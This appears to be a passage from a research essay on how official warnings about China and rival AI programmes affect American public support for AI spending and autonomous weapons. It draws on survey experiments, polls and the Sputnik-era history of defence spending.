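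The evidence that the party gaps stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that support rose. Trump's warning widened the gap on military spending by an estimated 0.20 points, with a margin of error from zero to about 0.4 points, which would have doubled the gap. The messenger may still have mattered, since the averages in the table show Republicans moving almost twice as far for Trump as for Biden, and Democrats almost twice as far for Biden as for Trump. The study is too small to confirm differences of a tenth of a point, but if they are real, a warning from the other party's leader has about half the effect of one from people's own leader, which is still far from backfiring. One strong Democrat wrote that they had little trust in the Trump administration but found the report credible, and a strong Republican called the Biden version surprisingly honest.

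As in Myrick's study, the warnings did not make Democrats and Republicans like each other more. Yeung and Xu measured this in four ways, including whether people would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party, and found no significant improvement on any measure.

### More support without more fear

The warnings raised support for tougher policies but did not measurably raise the belief that China is a threat. Yeung and Xu suggest a ceiling effect, because people who had not read a warning already rated the threat higher in 2023 than in 2019. The 2023 ratings in this group were 5.1 among Democrats and 5.7 among Republicans.

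This can be only part of the explanation. On that scale 5 means "somewhat agree", so the average Democrat could still have moved up by almost two points. It may matter more that people had already heard the claims, since a familiar claim gives no new reason for alarm. The order of the questions may also have hidden an effect. Participants rated the four policies before they rated the threat, so even those who had read no warning had just been thinking about cutting trade and scientific ties with China.

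A warning can change policy views without making people more afraid of China. It may remind them of a danger they already know about as they answer, or it may link that danger to a particular remedy. Yeung and Xu chose policies to match the points in the warning. Someone who learns that China subsidises its companies has a reason to want subsidies at home, even if they think China is no more dangerous than before.

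If this is right, officials who want money for AI need to persuade people that it answers a threat they already believe in, not that China is a graver threat than they thought. But support that depends on a reminder may fade once people stop thinking about the threat, and Yeung and Xu measured support within minutes of the reminder.

### How much agreement there was about China

Yeung and Xu attribute the difference between their results and Myrick's to timing. They argue that by 2023 the parties largely agreed that China was a threat, so people found even a warning from the other party credible and did not react along party lines.

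Their own figures support only half of this, because both parties had become more alarmed since 2019 but had not moved closer together. The gap between them was 0.5 points in 2019 and about 0.6 in 2023. Both parties were highly concerned, though, and perhaps that is enough to make people accept a warning from the other side.

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, doubt that there was ever much agreement about China. In December 2022 they asked 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts whether the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, threatened American interests. On a scale from 0 to 6, Republicans in the public rated the threat 0.28 points higher than Democrats did. Among people who had worked on policy in the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, the party gap was 1.05 points. These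 policymakers also rated the threat 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than the public, academics and think-tank researchers did. The finding suggests that the people who write official warnings are more worried than their audience and more divided by party, though infrastructure abroad is a narrow test of views on China and few voters think about it.

A simpler explanation for the different results is that the two studies asked about different policies. Myrick asked about using military force, while Yeung and Xu asked about budgets, trade and research. Yeung and Xu reply that, before anyone read a warning, the parties were about as far apart on the policies in their study as on Myrick's. They also cite an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand on 24 other issues, in which arguments persuaded people about as much even when they learned that their own party's leader disagreed. Neither point settles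 the matter, because people may care more about who proposes one policy than another even when both divide the parties equally. For example, voters may care more about who would command a war than about who would sign a subsidy. AI spending resembles the policies Yeung and Xu studied, while using AI in a confrontation with China is closer to Myrick's.

American opinion of China has softened since 2024. The share of Americans who call China an enemy fell from 42 percent that year to 28 percent in January 2026, according to *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). It halved among Democrats, from 28 to 14 percent, and fell from 59 to 44 percent among Republicans. Most Democrats now call China a competitor. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* reported in October 2025 that a majority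 of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, while Republicans still focused on limiting its rise. In the Council's survey that year, 66 percent of Republicans saw China's rise as a threat, compared with half of all Americans (*Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*).

A warning issued now has more room to raise fear among people who have become less afraid of China. But if Yeung and Xu are right that shared concern made the messenger's party unimportant in 2023, it should matter more in 2026, now that concern has fallen, and the results may look more like Myrick's.

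### Vivid threats and agreement among leaders

The warnings in these experiments were dry summaries of intelligence reports, and they did not bring the parties together. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) tested more detailed and dramatic warnings about China, with images, in a series of experiments. These warnings did not reduce polarisation on their own, but they did when participants also learned that policymakers from both parties agreed about the danger.

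As participants became more united, they also became more willing to break accepted limits on the use of force against China. A leader who uses a frightening warning to reduce political divisions at home might therefore make it easier to start a war abroad.

Warnings about China can also divide Americans along lines other than party. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of American news coverage and its effects, includes an experiment in which people read accounts of China as a threat. Readers became more supportive of tough policies towards China, whether the threat was to the United States or to another country. They also became more resentful of Asian Americans. Both effects were strongest among Republicans.

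Politicians partly meet Schwartz and Tierney's condition in the case of AI. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes members of Congress from both parties who speak of a race with China but draw different conclusions from it. Representative Barr wanted more coal production to power data centres, and the Republican Jake Ellzey called for investment in energy, while Democrats often used the race to criticise the Trump administration. Voters who hear that both parties fear China but blame each other for falling behind get a much weaker signal of agreement than Schwartz and Tierney's participants did.

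### Civil liberties

After 9/11, Americans who expected more terrorism were more willing to give up civil liberties. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) asked whether a warning about China has more of this effect when it comes from the reader's own political side. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a warning almost identical to Myrick's, randomly attributed to a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. They then answered six questions on seven-point scales, including three about restrictions on social media and foreign software. A ban on a Chinese chatbot would raise similar issues.

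Everyone in the experiment read the warning, so the results can show only whether it matters who issues warnings about China, not whether the warnings make people give up liberties. In the sample as a whole, the source did not matter. Changing the think tank's party moved no average by more than 0.13 points.

Results differed by party. Republicans' support for a politician who would ban certain social media platforms averaged 4.9 after a nonpartisan warning, 4.7 after one from a Republican-leaning think tank, and 4.4 after a Democratic-leaning one. Democrats' support barely changed between the nonpartisan and Democratic-leaning warnings. The lower Republican support after the Democratic-leaning warning looks like distrust of the other side, but support also fell slightly after the Republican-leaning one, though bin Oslan had expected people to give up more for a messenger from their own party.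 On whether the president may ignore the Supreme Court in matters of national security, Republicans were least willing to agree after a Republican-leaning warning. Democrats were slightly more willing.

Joe Biden was president at the time, and Bin Oslan suggests that any mention of a party may have reminded people who would be using the new powers. That would have made Republicans warier of those powers, whichever think tank had issued the warning. Bin Oslan proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and it does not fit all six questions. Only 3 of 12 comparisons between the parties' reactions were statistically significant, although chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

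Bin Oslan also points out that a think tank is a weaker messenger than a president and that participants did not have to write about what they had read. A warning from Biden or Trump might have had clearer effects.

### When the messenger's party matters

A warning can increase support for tougher policies in both parties without making them less divided. Suppose 55 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support more spending on AI, and a warning adds 10 points in each party. Half of Democrats now support the spending, which may be enough to pass a budget, but the parties are still 15 points apart. Their supporters also like each other no more than before, because a person can accept an opponent's claim about China without thinking better of the opponent.

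The messenger's party seems to matter most when the parties do not already share a concern about the danger and when a prominent politician delivers the warning. Trump's name widened the gap between the parties in 2019, but neither president's name clearly widened it in 2023, when concern was high in both parties. If bin Oslan's explanation is right, the messenger's party may also matter more when the policy would give new powers to whoever is in office. It should matter less when party leaders visibly agree.

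By these standards, a warning from President Trump about Chinese AI is likely to divide people more than the warnings of 2023 did. Silver and Clancy found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Republicans but 11 percent of Democrats trusted Trump to make good decisions about China. The security agencies that accused Chinese companies of copying American models are more like Myrick's nonpartisan experts, as long as people still see them as nonpartisan and Trump does not become the main person associated with the accusation.

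Even a warning that both parties accept does not determine which AI policy they will support. The experiments offered people tougher policies with few trade-offs. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules to staying ahead of China.

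## Support for military AI when rivals are building it

Warnings about China slightly raised support for military spending in Yeung and Xu's experiment. Military AI is a harder case than an ordinary defence budget because many people object on moral grounds to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. When officials warn that a rival is building such weapons, the public has to weigh that objection against the fear of falling behind. Researchers have studied this choice in polls and experiments about AI, which provide more direct evidence than studies of terror alerts or general warnings about China. But only one of the experiments quoted a government official.

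### The dispute over "killer robots"

The campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*. It based one of its arguments on the Martens Clause, a Hague Convention provision under which states are to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law does not yet cover a practice. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, wanted to know whether the public was as appalled as the campaigners believed.

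In 2013 Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, inviting them to explain their views in their own words and giving them no arguments for or against. She recalled on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that a majority opposed the weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel surveyed. Most supporters wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

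Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of her question for a 2016 article. Among people who read no arguments, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support was higher among people who first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

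Carpenter objected that leading questions can get people to say almost anything. She also thought the experiment was one-sided, because Horowitz tested reasons to support the weapons but no scenarios in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. Finally, she argued that conscience is what holds people back when breaking a moral rule would be useful, so the fact that some people give way under pressure does not show that the rule is weak.

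Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so the way politicians and campaigners present the subject will shape their opinions, and he wanted to know how far those opinions could move. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without being given a scenario in which they performed worse, so Horowitz left that scenario out. He also pointed out that a neutral question is ambiguous too, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones.

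Carpenter and Horowitz were largely answering different questions, since Carpenter measured public opinion before any attempt at persuasion and Horowitz measured the effect of such attempts. An official warning is an attempt at persuasion, so Horowitz's method is the better guide to its effect. But Carpenter's complaint about one-sided arguments still applies, because a government that warns about a rival's weapons will usually face critics who describe malfunctions and civilian deaths.

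Opposition was also common outside the United States. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that 22 percent supported using the weapons. Two thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Support was unusually high in Israel, at 41 percent, but 74 percent of South Koreans were opposed. Both countries have had hostile neighbours for decades, so a serious military threat does not by itself make people accept autonomous weapons.

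### An official, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China in June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. According to this opening text, the two countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A comparison group of 510 people read nothing else, and the others read one of three messages:

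- **The official.** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. In a leaked memo, a senior official at the National Security Council, which advises the president, compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and said that China was on a path to "getting there first".
- **Musk.** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or could not control, and cause a catastrophe, such as a rapid automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. The entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
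- **Hawking.** This message had the same paragraph about catastrophe. The physicist Stephen Hawking then warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but added that with proper management it could do good for the world.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The averages below, calculated from Zhang and Dafoe's response tables, leave out people who answered "I don't know".

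| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Official | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Musk | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Hawking | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Only the Musk message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with investing in military AI by 27 percent. This figure fits a relative drop in the average score. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by 31 percent, but the fall is 27 percent if each "I don't know" counts as an average answer. The figure cannot mean 27 percentage points, because the share of people who agreed fell by only 3 points.

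A percentage change like this depends on where the scale puts zero. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or by 5 percent. The change is better described as equivalent to one person in five moving down one step. In their summary, they write that the message "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.19-point fall is about 0.16. The fall was also the only clear result among six comparisons (three messages on two policies), and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong roughly one time in ten. The Hawking message is another reason for caution, because it described the same catastrophe but left support for investment almost unchanged. Perhaps Musk's message lowered support because he blamed the competition for a future war, or perhaps Hawking's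 hopeful ending cancelled out the alarm.

The official's call to stay ahead of China did not raise support for investment. Average support was 0.09 points lower than in the comparison group, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so the true effect is unlikely to be a rise of more than about 0.07. In 2023, Yeung and Xu found increases in support for military spending on a scale of the same length, and nearly all of them were larger than 0.07 points.

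The difference may come from what the comparison groups read. Yeung and Xu's comparison group read nothing, whereas Zhang and Dafoe told all their participants that an arms race with China was beginning. The statement about investment then repeated that the aim was to avoid falling behind China, so their comparison group had read the official's main argument twice before answering. Their experiment therefore shows how much the official added to a warning about a rival that people had already read, but little about the effect of the warning as a whole.

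The message is also an imperfect example of an official warning because it came from a leaked memo, whereas governments issue warnings in public. Some readers may have found the memo more candid than a public warning, and others less authoritative. Zhang and Dafoe did not name the official, though they did name Musk and Hawking, who were famous.

None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation with China. About half of each group wanted to cooperate and about half wanted to invest more. The correlation between the two answers, which GovAI also reports, was only −0.05, so a person's view on investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. In another part of the survey, 78 percent of those asked said banning lethal autonomous weapons was a very or somewhat important task for governments and technology companies. Many Americans evidently want their country to keep up in military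 AI and also want limits on how anyone uses it.

### If other countries build the weapons first

Gallup found a much larger difference when it asked about autonomous weapons in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. According to Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. In a scenario where other nations had developed them first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent were against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May, and that strong support was 13 points higher in that scenario, at 25 percent. The headline names China, but Gallup's account mentions only other nations.

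Axios describes people changing their opinions, which would mean that the same people answered both questions. Gallup's account does not make clear whether they did. If they did, the second question may have shown them what the pollsters were interested in, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the changed situation called for it. If Gallup instead put each question to a different random half of the sample, the 14-point gap is a treatment effect with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case, but only the second design would make the poll as good as an experiment.

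A question of this kind also differs from a warning. Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built the weapons, so they had no reason to doubt it. When an official says the same thing, people may not believe it, or may already assume it. In the same survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many of them must already have expected rivals to build AI weapons, yet only 39 percent of Americans wanted their own country to build them before Gallup mentioned rivals doing so. As with Yeung and Xu's warnings, reminding people of a threat may affect their support more than giving them new information.

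The word "first" may also matter, because someone who thinks it wrong to start an arms race can still think it right to respond to one. That justification applies when officials warn that a rival is ahead, but not when they warn that the United States must protect its lead.

Still, almost a third of Americans opposed the weapons even if other countries had them. Horowitz and Sarah Maxey later found that some opponents reject the idea of a machine deciding who dies, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well enough. A warning about a rival is much more likely to persuade the second group. The finding also helps settle the earlier dispute, because it suggests that the opposition is partly moral, as Carpenter argued, but not entirely, as Horowitz argued.

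### Rivals and allies

In a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *AI on the Battlefield?*) found that people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after reading that rivals, or allies, were developing them. This is the clearest experimental evidence that news of foreign programmes raises support, and it concerns AI directly, but the experiment tested the effect of the information rather than of a government's warning.

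DiGiuseppe and his colleagues conclude that concern for security can override people's opposition to weapons they regard as taboo. This plausibly explains the result for rivals, but it is less clear why allies' weapons had a similar effect, since few Americans would expect an ally to attack them. People may have reasoned that allies would build the weapons only if they saw a serious threat. Or they may have found the weapons more acceptable once friendly democracies were building them. Some may not have wanted America to fall behind any other country, including an ally.

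If people support AI weapons because they fear a rival, officials seeking that support have to convince them that the rival is dangerous. If people mainly want reassurance that the weapons are normal, an announcement that Britain or Japan is building them might work just as well, without making anyone more afraid of China.

In the experiment, news of other countries' weapons did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Zhang and Dafoe's results are consistent with this, since their respondents saw investment and cooperation as almost unrelated. A government that warns about a rival's weapons may therefore win support for building its own without losing support for arms control. However, the experiment divided 2,500 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed a change of a few points.

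Differences between the two experiments may explain why the results for rivals seem to contradict Zhang and Dafoe's finding that the official's message had no effect. DiGiuseppe and his colleagues told people what other countries were doing, while the official's message mostly added an argument to a fact that everyone had already read. DiGiuseppe's experiment was also about lethal weapons, which more people initially oppose than oppose military AI in general. The seven years of progress in AI between the experiments may also have made a difference, although no study has asked the same questions at both times.

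### The enemy and the risk of mistakes

Public support for military AI may depend less on who the enemy is than on what other countries are building. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the description made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons.

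The researchers had expected that support might depend on whether the enemy was a state or a terrorist group. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists as the target, which could have made Americans look more willing to use autonomous weapons than they would be in a war between states. The new result reduces that concern. It does not show that rivals are unimportant, because both versions described an enemy and the question was about using the weapons in a conflict. Neither version compared an enemy that had autonomous weapons with one that did not.

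Rosendorf and his colleagues also told some participants about the risk that a weapon would identify the wrong target, and people in all four countries reacted similarly. An earlier experiment on 999 Americans, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Carpenter had wanted Horowitz to include drawbacks like these. Both findings suggest that opponents of a weapons programme can reply effectively to a warning about a rival by saying that the weapons cannot be trusted to hit the right people.

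Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. If Chinese officials warn about American weapons while American officials warn about Chinese ones, both publics may therefore be receptive. But people in China may answer questions about their country's weapons more cautiously than people elsewhere, so comparing levels of support is less reliable than comparing how people reacted to the messages.

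### Opinion in nine countries

Military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in January 2026 how appropriate they found six uses of it. They surveyed 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Three uses did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

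People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses. The fully autonomous defence system was the least popular everywhere, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Earlier polls found majorities against "killer robots", but the researchers here did not use that term. They asked about a system that defends against enemy forces on a battlefield, which is easier to accept than one that hunts people down.

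People can also support one military use of AI, such as reading satellite images, and still want humans involved in decisions to kill. Rocco's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports an American poll for an advocacy group in which 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement.

Jungherr and his colleagues then looked at which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together. The estimates below show how much higher support was, on the seven-point scale, for each extra point on an attitude, holding constant the other attitudes and the person's age, sex and education.

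| Attitude | Difference in support per point |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| The international order works | +0.10 |
| Machines must never decide to kill | −0.01 |

The belief that AI is good for society mattered most by far. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to support for military AI overall, though it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous system. Most people seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general. If so, a government could lose support for military AI because people come to dislike AI at work or at school, whatever officials say about China. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that Americans' optimism about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs declined over the previous year.

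The survey gives only limited support to the idea that fear of a rival drives opinion. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, but the differences were small: about 0.05 points for each step on the trust scale, or 0.3 points between the most and the least trusting. Distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more supportive. Jungherr and his colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who think the world is lawless will want stronger weapons.

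This does not contradict the experiments, because someone can distrust China for years without knowing whether it is building AI weapons, or without thinking about AI at all until an official makes the connection. But it suggests that a general dislike of a rival does not by itself lead people to support military AI.

### Why people who see more risk are more supportive

People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, the reverse of what Jungherr and his colleagues had predicted before they collected the data. The link is modest. Support would differ by about 0.6 points between otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the risk scale, compared with 2.7 points for the benefits scale.

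One explanation the researchers offer is the security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears that others will, and all end up less safe. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own country must have it too. This would fit the Gallup poll and the findings of DiGiuseppe and his colleagues. If it is correct, a warning about AI's dangers could increase public support for military AI even if the official who gave it wanted restraint.

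There are two reasons to doubt that people were thinking of an arms race. The survey measured risk with statements about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, none of which mentioned war or foreign rivals. The link should also have been strongest where a rival is closest, as in Taiwan and Finland, but it was much the same across the nine countries.

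Jungherr and his colleagues also suggest that some people simply regard AI as important. Someone who follows the news about AI may believe that it will do both great good and great harm, and may assume that armies will use it. This explains the similarity between countries better than the security dilemma does.

The links may also arise simply because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey says, or to choose high numbers. They would score high on AI's benefits, its risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI, so all of these would appear to be related. Three of the table's positive links, including both of those that surprised the researchers, fit this pattern. So does another odd result, that people with stronger moral objections to autonomous killing were very slightly more supportive of the non-lethal uses. This tendency cannot explain everything,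 since moral objections did lower support for the fully autonomous system, but it could account for a link as small as the one with risk.

This is a correlation between opinions people held at the same time, so it does not show that making someone more worried about AI would make them more supportive of its military use. The experiments that come closest to testing that idea suggest the opposite. Zhang and Dafoe's message about a third world war slightly lowered support for investing in military AI, and people who believe that autonomous weapons make more mistakes are less favourable towards them. An official warning that AI may escape human control would probably raise the same doubts about an army's AI as about a company's.

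The effect of a warning about AI's dangers on support for military AI may depend on which other warnings people have heard. Researchers could test this by giving people a warning about AI's dangers, a warning that a rival is building AI weapons, both or neither. If the security dilemma explains the effect, the warning about dangers should raise support among people who also read about the rival, and lower it or leave it unchanged among those who did not.

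## From warnings to government spending: Sputnik and AI

A government has to find the money to build military AI, whatever people tell pollsters about it. A warning can lead to new spending by alarming voters, who then press politicians to act, or by alarming officials and legislators, who then spend more whether or not voters are worried.

The American reaction to Sputnik is the best-known case of a rival's technical success leading a government to spend more. It is only an analogy for AI, since it concerned rockets, but it has shaped thinking about AI. In 2021, for example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI, proposed a new version of an education law that Congress passed after Sputnik.

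Polls from the time of Sputnik fit the second route better, though the popular account follows the first. American Heritage's *The Horror of Sputnik—and the Real Good It Did* (2007) describes Americans as shocked and terrified by the satellite, and afterwards insisting on an energetic space programme.

### How worried Americans were

In October 1958, a year after Sputnik's launch, the social psychologists Donald Michael and Raymond Bauer spoke at a seminar in Washington on how Americans react to threats. According to the seminar's record, *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), Michael divided Americans into policymakers, the "issue-makers" of the mass media, and everyone else. He said the first two groups generally assumed that the public was far more aroused than it was. If Sputnik caused any trauma, he argued, it "occurred in Washington and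 not among the general public".

Michael's evidence came mostly from polls. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 percent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36 percent that it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent that it was at least level. Gallup found that half of a sample in Washington and Chicago regarded Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and that 60 percent expected the next great advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months to do so.

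Many people knew too little about satellites to be frightened by Sputnik. In a Baltimore survey before the launch, 60 percent had heard of earth satellites, but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were. These figures barely changed after the launch, despite immense news coverage.

These polls are better evidence against panic than against concern. In the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, the first two groups together made up 49 percent who thought their country was behind, and those who expected it to catch up may have expected the government to pay for it. The journalist Samuel Lubell, whom Michael also cited, sensed that people in New Jersey had misgivings beneath their unconcern and felt the country had to do something at once. None of the polls Michael quoted included a question about spending, so the public may well have been willing to pay for spending it had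 not demanded.

The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), written within two weeks of the launch, is more dramatic and refers to near-hysteria in the United States. But it was an informal analysis, and its account of the national mood may have been based on newspapers, which is the mistake Michael described.

Another survey supports Michael. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, reports that the pollster Claude Robinson found 95 percent of Americans were aware of Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80 percent thought the United States was at least even or would soon catch up. Robinson ran the Opinion Research Corporation, so his evidence may partly overlap with Michael's. He also included data collected after America had launched its own satellite, when people had less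 reason to worry.

### Who raised the alarm

Sputnik is an imperfect example of an official warning because the most senior official, President Eisenhower, tried to calm the public. Five days after the launch, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His press secretary called it a matter of scientific interest and denied that the United States had ever been in a race.

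Other politicians disagreed. Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik further proof of growing communist superiority in missiles and blamed the president's thrift. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, warned that whoever controlled space would have total control over the earth. Newspapers attacked Eisenhower for complacency. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, cited in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis, some sincerely and some to hurt the president. He adds that scientists and the defence industry saw a chance to get more government money.

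Polls taken before and after Sputnik would therefore measure the combined effect of a Soviet achievement, the president's reassurances and his opponents' warnings. Sputnik did not rally the public behind Eisenhower, whose popularity fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November. But the economy was also struggling, and he had sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not lowered his popularity any further.

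Michael thought that Washington had taken its cue from the newspapers. If so, public opinion may have affected the budget even though most of the public was calm, because politicians thought voters were alarmed. Bauer described how politicians could have made a similar mistake over trade policy. In polls from 1953 to 1955, a majority supported the law under which the United States negotiated lower tariffs, but 90 percent of letters to Congress on the subject favoured protection. A member of Congress who judged public opinion by the mail would have wrongly concluded that most people wanted protection.

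### What the government spent

Eisenhower told his advisers that he did not want to spend money just because the public was pressing him to, but he accepted an increase of about $2 billion in the defence budget, when total military spending was below $50 billion a year. Early in 1958 the Defense Department put its space work under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency, later known as DARPA. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The administration had proposed a four-year education programme costing $1.6 billion.

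NASA grew much larger than Eisenhower had wanted. By 1966 it was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014). But most of that money was for putting people on the Moon, a goal President Kennedy set in 1961 after further Soviet successes.

Sputnik also had less influence on some of the other spending than it seems. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, recalled that before the launch he and Eisenhower had decided to concentrate on mathematics and science, because disputes over desegregation were blocking their plan to build classrooms. Sputnik made an existing proposal easier to pass. Missile spending had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

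Research budgets show the same pattern. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 report, puts government spending on research and development at 0.72 percent of national income in 1953, 1.3 percent in 1957 and a peak of 1.86 percent in 1964. The share therefore grew by about 0.15 percentage points a year in the four years before Sputnik and about 0.08 points a year in the seven years after it. American Heritage notes that basic research more than tripled as a share of the economy, from 0.12 percent in 1953 to 0.38 percent in 1968, but this comparison also starts four years too early to measure Sputnik's effect.

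Without Sputnik, growth might have slowed sooner, and nobody can know by how much. The satellite's clearest effects were the new agencies and the education law, which politicians put in place within a year while most of the public was not especially worried.

### The missile gap

In November 1957 Eisenhower received a much more alarming official warning. He had asked the Gaither Committee to study shelters against nuclear attack, but it assessed the whole of American defence. It assumed that the Soviet Union was already ahead in long-range missiles, and warned that by 1959 America's nuclear bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. Its main proposals would have cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

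The report was secret, but somebody leaked it within weeks. The Washington Post reported that it portrayed the United States as in the gravest danger in its history. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". Two who pressed the issue, Johnson and Symington, were leading candidates for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination.

The warning was wrong. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures showed that Soviet long-range missiles were still in early testing, with no preparations to deploy them. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the Soviet lead at no more than a few months. Eisenhower knew this but would not reveal the flights, so he could not publish the evidence to answer his critics. The committee had also failed to consider how likely the Soviet Union was to attack, according to the historian David Snead.

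Eisenhower thus conceded the $2 billion partly in response to a danger that did not exist, although the committee had wanted more. A rise in spending after a warning shows that the warning persuaded someone with influence over the budget, not that it was accurate. The same problem can arise with AI when a government says a rival is catching up but keeps its evidence secret.

### How spending changes public demand

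Even when voters do want more spending, their demand may not last once they get it. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. The model in Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, is a subtraction:

support for more spending = preferred level − actual level

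Suppose the public wants the government to spend $10 billion a year on AI, and the government spends $8 billion. A warning raises the amount the public wants to $13 billion, and Congress responds by raising spending to $12 billion. Later the alarm wears off, but the budget stays at $12 billion.

| Stage | Preferred level | Actual level | Support for more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | $10bn | $8bn | +2 |
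| After the warning | $13bn | $8bn | +5 |
| After the new budget | $13bn | $12bn | +1 |
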